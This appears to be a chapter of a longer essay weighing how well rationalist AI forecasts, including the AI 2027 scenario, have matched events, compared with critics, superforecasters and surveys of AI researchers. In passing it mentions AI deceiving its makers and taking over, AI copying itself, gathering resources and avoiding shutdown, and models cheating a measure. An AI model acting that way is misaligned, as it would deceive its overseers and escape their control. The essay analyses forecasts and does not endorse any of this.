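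That 65% may be a slightly unfair measure of the scenario's accuracy. AI Futures Project (2026) explains that its team had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. A few months after AI 2027 came out, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. So part of the shortfall comes from a mistake about what AI could already do for programmers. That mistake still counts against the team, because people who misjudge how useful AI is today have a harder time forecasting how useful it will be next year.

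*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside count from April 2026, rated 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as "confirmed", "ahead" or "on track". Only 14 of these were confirmed, and they are the firmest part of the count because a prediction that is on track can still fail. Of the rest, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were too early to test. According to the tracker, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can fully automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because progress had sped up.

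Events since then have stayed fairly close to the scenario. In it, AI makes research at a leading company 50% faster in early 2026 and three times faster by January 2027. METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by November 2026, which falls between those figures, though nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help was the cause. The scenario was too fast, but only by months or a year, and many people at the time had dismissed it as science fiction. Its most alarming part, in which AI deceives its makers and takes over, is still in the future, so these comparisons don't test it.

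### Does the community know how calibrated it is?

Rationalists talk a lot about calibration but have collected surprisingly little data on their own. The organisers of LessWrong's survey have sometimes included a test question. One year they asked respondents when Newton published his *Principia* and how sure they were that their answer was close. If a thousand people share the same wrong idea of when Newton lived, they will all get the date wrong, so their answers amount to little more than one test. The question also doesn't measure their judgement of AI.

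Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a more relevant survey, in which the website AI Digest invited people to forecast a year of AI progress. AI Digest chose the questions partly to track something like the AI 2027 view of the world. This is the right kind of test because the questions are about AI and the answers are known within a year. But the survey recruited people interested in forecasting AI, whether or not they were rationalists, so it can't isolate the effect of the rationalists' methods.

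Individual members have done more to check their predictions. Scott Alexander publicly graded his own yearly predictions for several years and was usually close to well calibrated, although most of them concerned politics, the economy or his own life. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, in areas from video games to mathematics, and checked them in August.

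Five predictions made with 80% confidence are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A calibrated forecaster would get all five right 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and three or fewer right 26% of the time. With a hundred unrelated predictions, the same forecaster would nearly always get between 70 and 90 right, so getting only 60 right would be a clear sign of overconfidence. Nobody seems to have published a hundred resolved predictions about AI, all made at the same confidence level.

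### The critics' own predictions

The sceptics also made predictions. In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding because engineers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not because clever programs were rewriting themselves. This described where progress would come from over the next several years much better than Yudkowsky's basement scenario did.

But Cegłowski drew the wrong conclusion from it. He found these simple networks reassuring because he thought they could be improved only by retraining them on more data, so they couldn't behave as the superintelligence argument required. AI companies have since relied on such networks for their progress and found other ways to improve them, such as letting a model practise on problems and rewarding it for correct answers. By late 2026, AI also wrote most of the code at the leading labs, including code for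 training the next models.

Newport used the weakness of coding models at the time to argue that people had no good reason to expect superintelligence. That evidence was out of date after about a year. An essay based on what current models can't do will go out of date quickly if the models improve quickly, whichever side it supports.

Neither man stated a probability, so neither has a Brier score, and the same is true of any critic who merely calls something implausible. Christiano's score of 0.85 looks embarrassing only because he published a number. Christiano and Kokotajlo have been better about publishing probabilities than most of the people who accuse their community of making untestable claims. Yudkowsky has published them less consistently.

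### What a good record cannot show

Suppose someone considers three theories. In the first, AI progresses fast and a superintelligence could do nearly anything physics allows. In the second, AI progresses just as fast, but the need for experiments limits what a superintelligence can do. In the third, AI progresses slowly. The person starts with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%.

Several years of rapid progress follow, which had an 80% chance of happening if progress is naturally fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Bayesian updating gives these results:

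| Theory | Before | Chance of the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, nearly unlimited power | 10% | 80% | 21% |
| Fast progress, held back by experiments | 30% | 80% | 63% |
| Slow progress | 60% | 10% | 16% |

The rationalists' success gives some support to the theory of nearly unlimited power, which has doubled in probability. But all of that increase came from the slow theory becoming much less likely. The theory in which experiments matter is still three times as likely as the theory of nearly unlimited power, as it was at the start, because both predicted the evidence equally well. More evidence of the same kind could never raise the theory of nearly unlimited power above 25%.

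Justifying more than 25% confidence would require evidence on which the two fast theories make different predictions, and some of it could arrive before superintelligence does. One example is the number of experiments AI needs to find a working drug or material. If that number fell sharply with each new generation, the theory of nearly unlimited power would become more likely relative to its rival. It would become less likely if the number hardly fell while the models became much smarter, even if they had won many Olympiad medals.

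## Do people who build AI or forecast for a living disagree with the rationalists?

If rationalists expect too much of superintelligence because they have spent their lives thinking rather than building, people who build things should expect less of it. Newport assumes that builders do expect less. He trusts engineers to base their predictions on evidence and thinks rationalists have only conviction. Several organisations have now asked thousands of AI researchers and professional forecasters what they expect, so we can check his assumption.

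Newport's critic Steven named François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton as counterexamples to Newport's argument. All three are prominent AI researchers who doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, but according to Steven, they still think superintelligence is plausible or even likely within 20 years. Three examples are weak evidence, though, because it would be easy to find three engineers who held almost any view.

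### An experimenter who came round to thought experiments

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a machine learning research group at Berkeley, describes two approaches to the risks of future AI in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). People who take what he calls the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach imagine very advanced systems, use thought experiments such as the paperclip machine, and are willing to leave out the details.

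Engineers and philosophers both worry that an AI might pursue the wrong goal. An engineer might worry because software that recommends posts to keep people clicking has ended up promoting angry posts, while a philosopher might worry because of the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The philosophers are more confident that the problem is serious and more likely to think it could cause human extinction.

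Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side. He changed his mind because engineers themselves had observed that more of the same thing can behave in a new way. For example, uranium sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Similarly, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which smaller models could hardly do and nobody had designed it to do. An engineer who looks only at today's systems will miss whatever abilities appear next. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) therefore uses three guides to future AI: current systems, human beings, and thought experiments about machines that are extremely good at pursuing a goal.

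A reader of Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) objected that all his evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and asked whether the philosophers had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that each approach had its strengths. He thought people in machine learning typically relied 95% on experiment and 5% on philosophy, and he would prefer a split closer to half and half.

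The reader had a point, because thought experiments don't necessarily catch what extrapolation misses. But Steinhardt's experimental work led him to do more abstract reasoning, which counts against the idea that such work turns people away from it.

### What AI researchers expect

The most recent figures come from a single company, Anthropic. In August 2026 it put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and, through a polling firm, to 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

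In a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Park (2026) notes that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Anthropic's economists also fed each person's answers into a model of the economy. The implied American growth in 2030 was 17.1% for the median member of staff and 5.4% for the median member of the public. The economy normally grows by 2% or 3% a year, so even the public's answers implied unusually fast growth, if the model is right.

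*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them considered automating AI research to be among the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers agreed that AI might one day improve itself but disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers.

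The largest survey with published results dates from late 2023, when AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, replied. (AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results, according to its October 2025 *FAQ*.) The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

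*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the answers in such surveys depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, which sounds like much the same question, and got 2116. AI researchers therefore gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event, so their experience probably had not given them a precise idea of when it would happen.

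AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who got this version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The typical researcher therefore thought the danger was much smaller than MIRI's leaders do, who put it at 90%, but much greater than critics do who compare it to a UFO landing.

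None of this shows how powerful a superintelligence would be. AI Impacts came closest to measuring that in its 2022 survey, when it asked what would happen after machines had matched people at every task. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and a 60% chance that they would be within 30 years. So most expected superintelligence, but not the sudden leap that Yudkowsky had described. But just over half of those asked in 2023 thought there was at least an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The two results are hard to reconcile, and many respondents had probably thought about the matter for only a few minutes.

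*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, that fits the critics' theory better. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely superintelligence was to arrive within 30 years of human-level AI. The median answer was 75% across all the groups, but 50% among the 29 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers who replied. The other groups included people at a conference on general AI, who had presumably gone because they thought it was coming. The most-cited researchers were less confident, but as a group they didn't dismiss superintelligence.

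### The persuasion tournament

Superforecasters offer a different comparison with the rationalists because they have no stake in AI and a proven record. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, and the rest by doing very well on a public site for geopolitical questions.

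In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. Forecasts about extinction by 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other forecasters would say.

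The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. They put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at about 2% and 12%, respectively. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasion, hardly narrowed the gap.

Both groups underestimated AI progress on the tournament's short-term questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later checked. This may give someone who trusts the outside view less reason to side against the rationalists just because the best forecasters in the world had heard the arguments and were mostly unpersuaded. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to AI doing at least as well as it did.

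| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse on every line. A year earlier, with less information, Yudkowsky had given the Olympiad gold at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the superforecasters were further from the truth than either rationalist on the one question they all answered. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 by young AI professionals, who did better still on tests related to AI research, where their median predictions were mostly right. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance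 that it would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their task was easier, though, because they made their forecasts after ChatGPT's release and only had to look one year ahead instead of three.

This record is a reason to discount superforecasters' 2022 predictions of how fast AI would advance. It is a weaker reason to discount their predictions about extinction, because the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

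The experts' figures have a weakness too. About four in ten of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with about one in ten superforecasters, so the community whose judgement is in question may account for part of the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

### Two camps in one discussion

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It chose 22 superforecasters and domain experts, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and had them argue for eight weeks. The median participant spent about 31 hours on the project. They read background material, wrote out their reasons, questioned one another, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind.

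At the start, the worried group gave a median 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the disagreement.

The sceptics and the worried group also largely agreed that AI would outstrip people. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance of AI surpassing humans intellectually by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to something terrible for humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics thought that change would come slowly, that people would adapt to it, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The worried group thought that the arrival of something cleverer than us would itself be extraordinary, and that anyone who expected humans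 to stay in control needed to provide evidence for that.

The most useful crux the participants found was whether, before 2030, evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Thirty hours of argument had barely narrowed that gap, and they didn't expect the next few years of evidence to do much more. They seem to have started from different views of how the world usually works, which is much the same as the disagreement between the inside and the outside view.

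### How forecasters changed their minds

Events since then have changed the forecasters' views more than argument did. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

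The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did come, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' medians from the two questions gives only an approximate result, a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The experts are therefore much more cautious than most of Anthropic's staff, but the superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than the experts. In the nine months since the panel had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20.

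The panel may still be underestimating AI progress. In May 2026 its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. AI also solved its first Millennium Prize problem in 2026, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts had put the chance of this happening by 2040 at about 30% or less, while another quarter had put it at 81% or more.

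On the pace of AI, people who build AI or forecast for a living have mostly been revising their estimates towards those of the rationalists. Under the critics' theory, their practical experience should lead them to correct the rationalists' exaggerations instead.

### Builders against builders

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing the kind of neural networks on which modern AI depends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10% to 20%, Bengio's as 20%, and LeCun's as under 0.01%. These estimates differ by more than a thousandfold, which is too much to be explained by their different definitions of catastrophe.

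Hinton and LeCun also rely on general arguments rather than different experiments. Hinton is struck that a thousand copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then pool what they have learned, which brains cannot do. LeCun thinks that wanting to dominate has nothing to do with being intelligent, and that engineers will make AI safe by degrees, as they did jet engines. One could read arguments like these on LessWrong, because builders have to reason in the abstract about machines that don't exist yet, just as everyone else does.

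Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, hold views closer to Hinton's. Both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis expects AGI within a few years. Legg has said since at least 2011 that there is about an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he gave in an interview for LessWrong. He and Hassabis already had ties to the rationalists, having spoken in 2010 at a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. There they met Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first big investors. Agreement between such builders and the rationalists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had never met.

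Paul Christiano belongs to both groups. By 2023 he had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who wrote against Yudkowsky's book, is much calmer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either figure was high enough to need a plan.

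Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, was a moderate sceptic until the autumn of 2026. He had argued for a year and a half that models could not learn on the job as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and that he now expects it by 2030.

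Patel was persuaded by progress in mathematics, where models that could barely do school competition problems in 2024 were solving famous open problems two years later, even though they still couldn't ask deep questions or invent new fields. He thinks this matters even more for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while an AI company only wants to know whether a change makes its models better, and it can measure that. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

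A reader who used AI every day at work, and was seeing nothing like what Patel described, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used it daily too. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he expects AI to become superhuman at AI research first and at everything else soon afterwards. Another critic, Cindy Wu, answered that the hard part of research is defining a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

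That works better for the first half of his argument than for the second. Predicting unseen text well may show that a model has improved, but nobody can use such a measure to work out how long a superintelligence would need to develop a drug. Patel changed his mind because of results, as Newport would want, but those results were in mathematics and software.

### Whose experience counts?

The people closest to the technology expect the most from it, but this may be because those who expect the most go to work on it. In the Anthropic survey, 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. For selection alone to explain that gap, people who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up working at Anthropic. That is conceivable for a company whose founders built it around these beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk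 Before and After a Public Event* suggests how strong selection can be. People who had come to hear a talk on AI risk at Harvard were asked a version of the AI Impacts question before the talk, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for AI researchers.

Selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff but only 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The staff had better tools and more practice with them, so they had some evidence that others lacked.

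They also had money at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a workforce of true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the company's stock market listing. Anyone who owns shares in an AI company gains if the world believes that AI will soon be immensely powerful. The same interest should make that person play down the danger, so when builders say that their own product might kill everyone, money is a poor explanation of why they say it. (Some critics think that such talk is good advertising. That is harder to believe of Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely.)

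Superforecasters have neither problem, but as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction. People are also bad at estimating very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of other rare events, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Estimates that can change this much with how the question is asked are weak evidence that the risk is either high or low.

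A more basic difficulty is that training a neural network is not the kind of experience Kelly and titotal had in mind. An AI researcher who has never purified a protein may underestimate how slow and messy the physical world is just as badly as any rationalist. People with scientific backgrounds also disagree with each other. Amodei, a former biologist, expects far more from AI than titotal, a computational physicist, does.

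In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about AI and man-made epidemics. Most of the experts thought AI would not match a team of virologists on a written test of practical laboratory problems until 2030. AI had already done so in early 2025. Most of these experts had therefore underestimated AI despite knowing laboratories well, although solving problems in a written test is not the same as making an experiment work.

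Researchers could test the critics' theory more fairly by asking a few hundred chemists, biologists and materials scientists how much of their own work a superintelligence could do without new experiments. They could then compare the answers with those of AI researchers and rationalists, but nobody seems to have done this.
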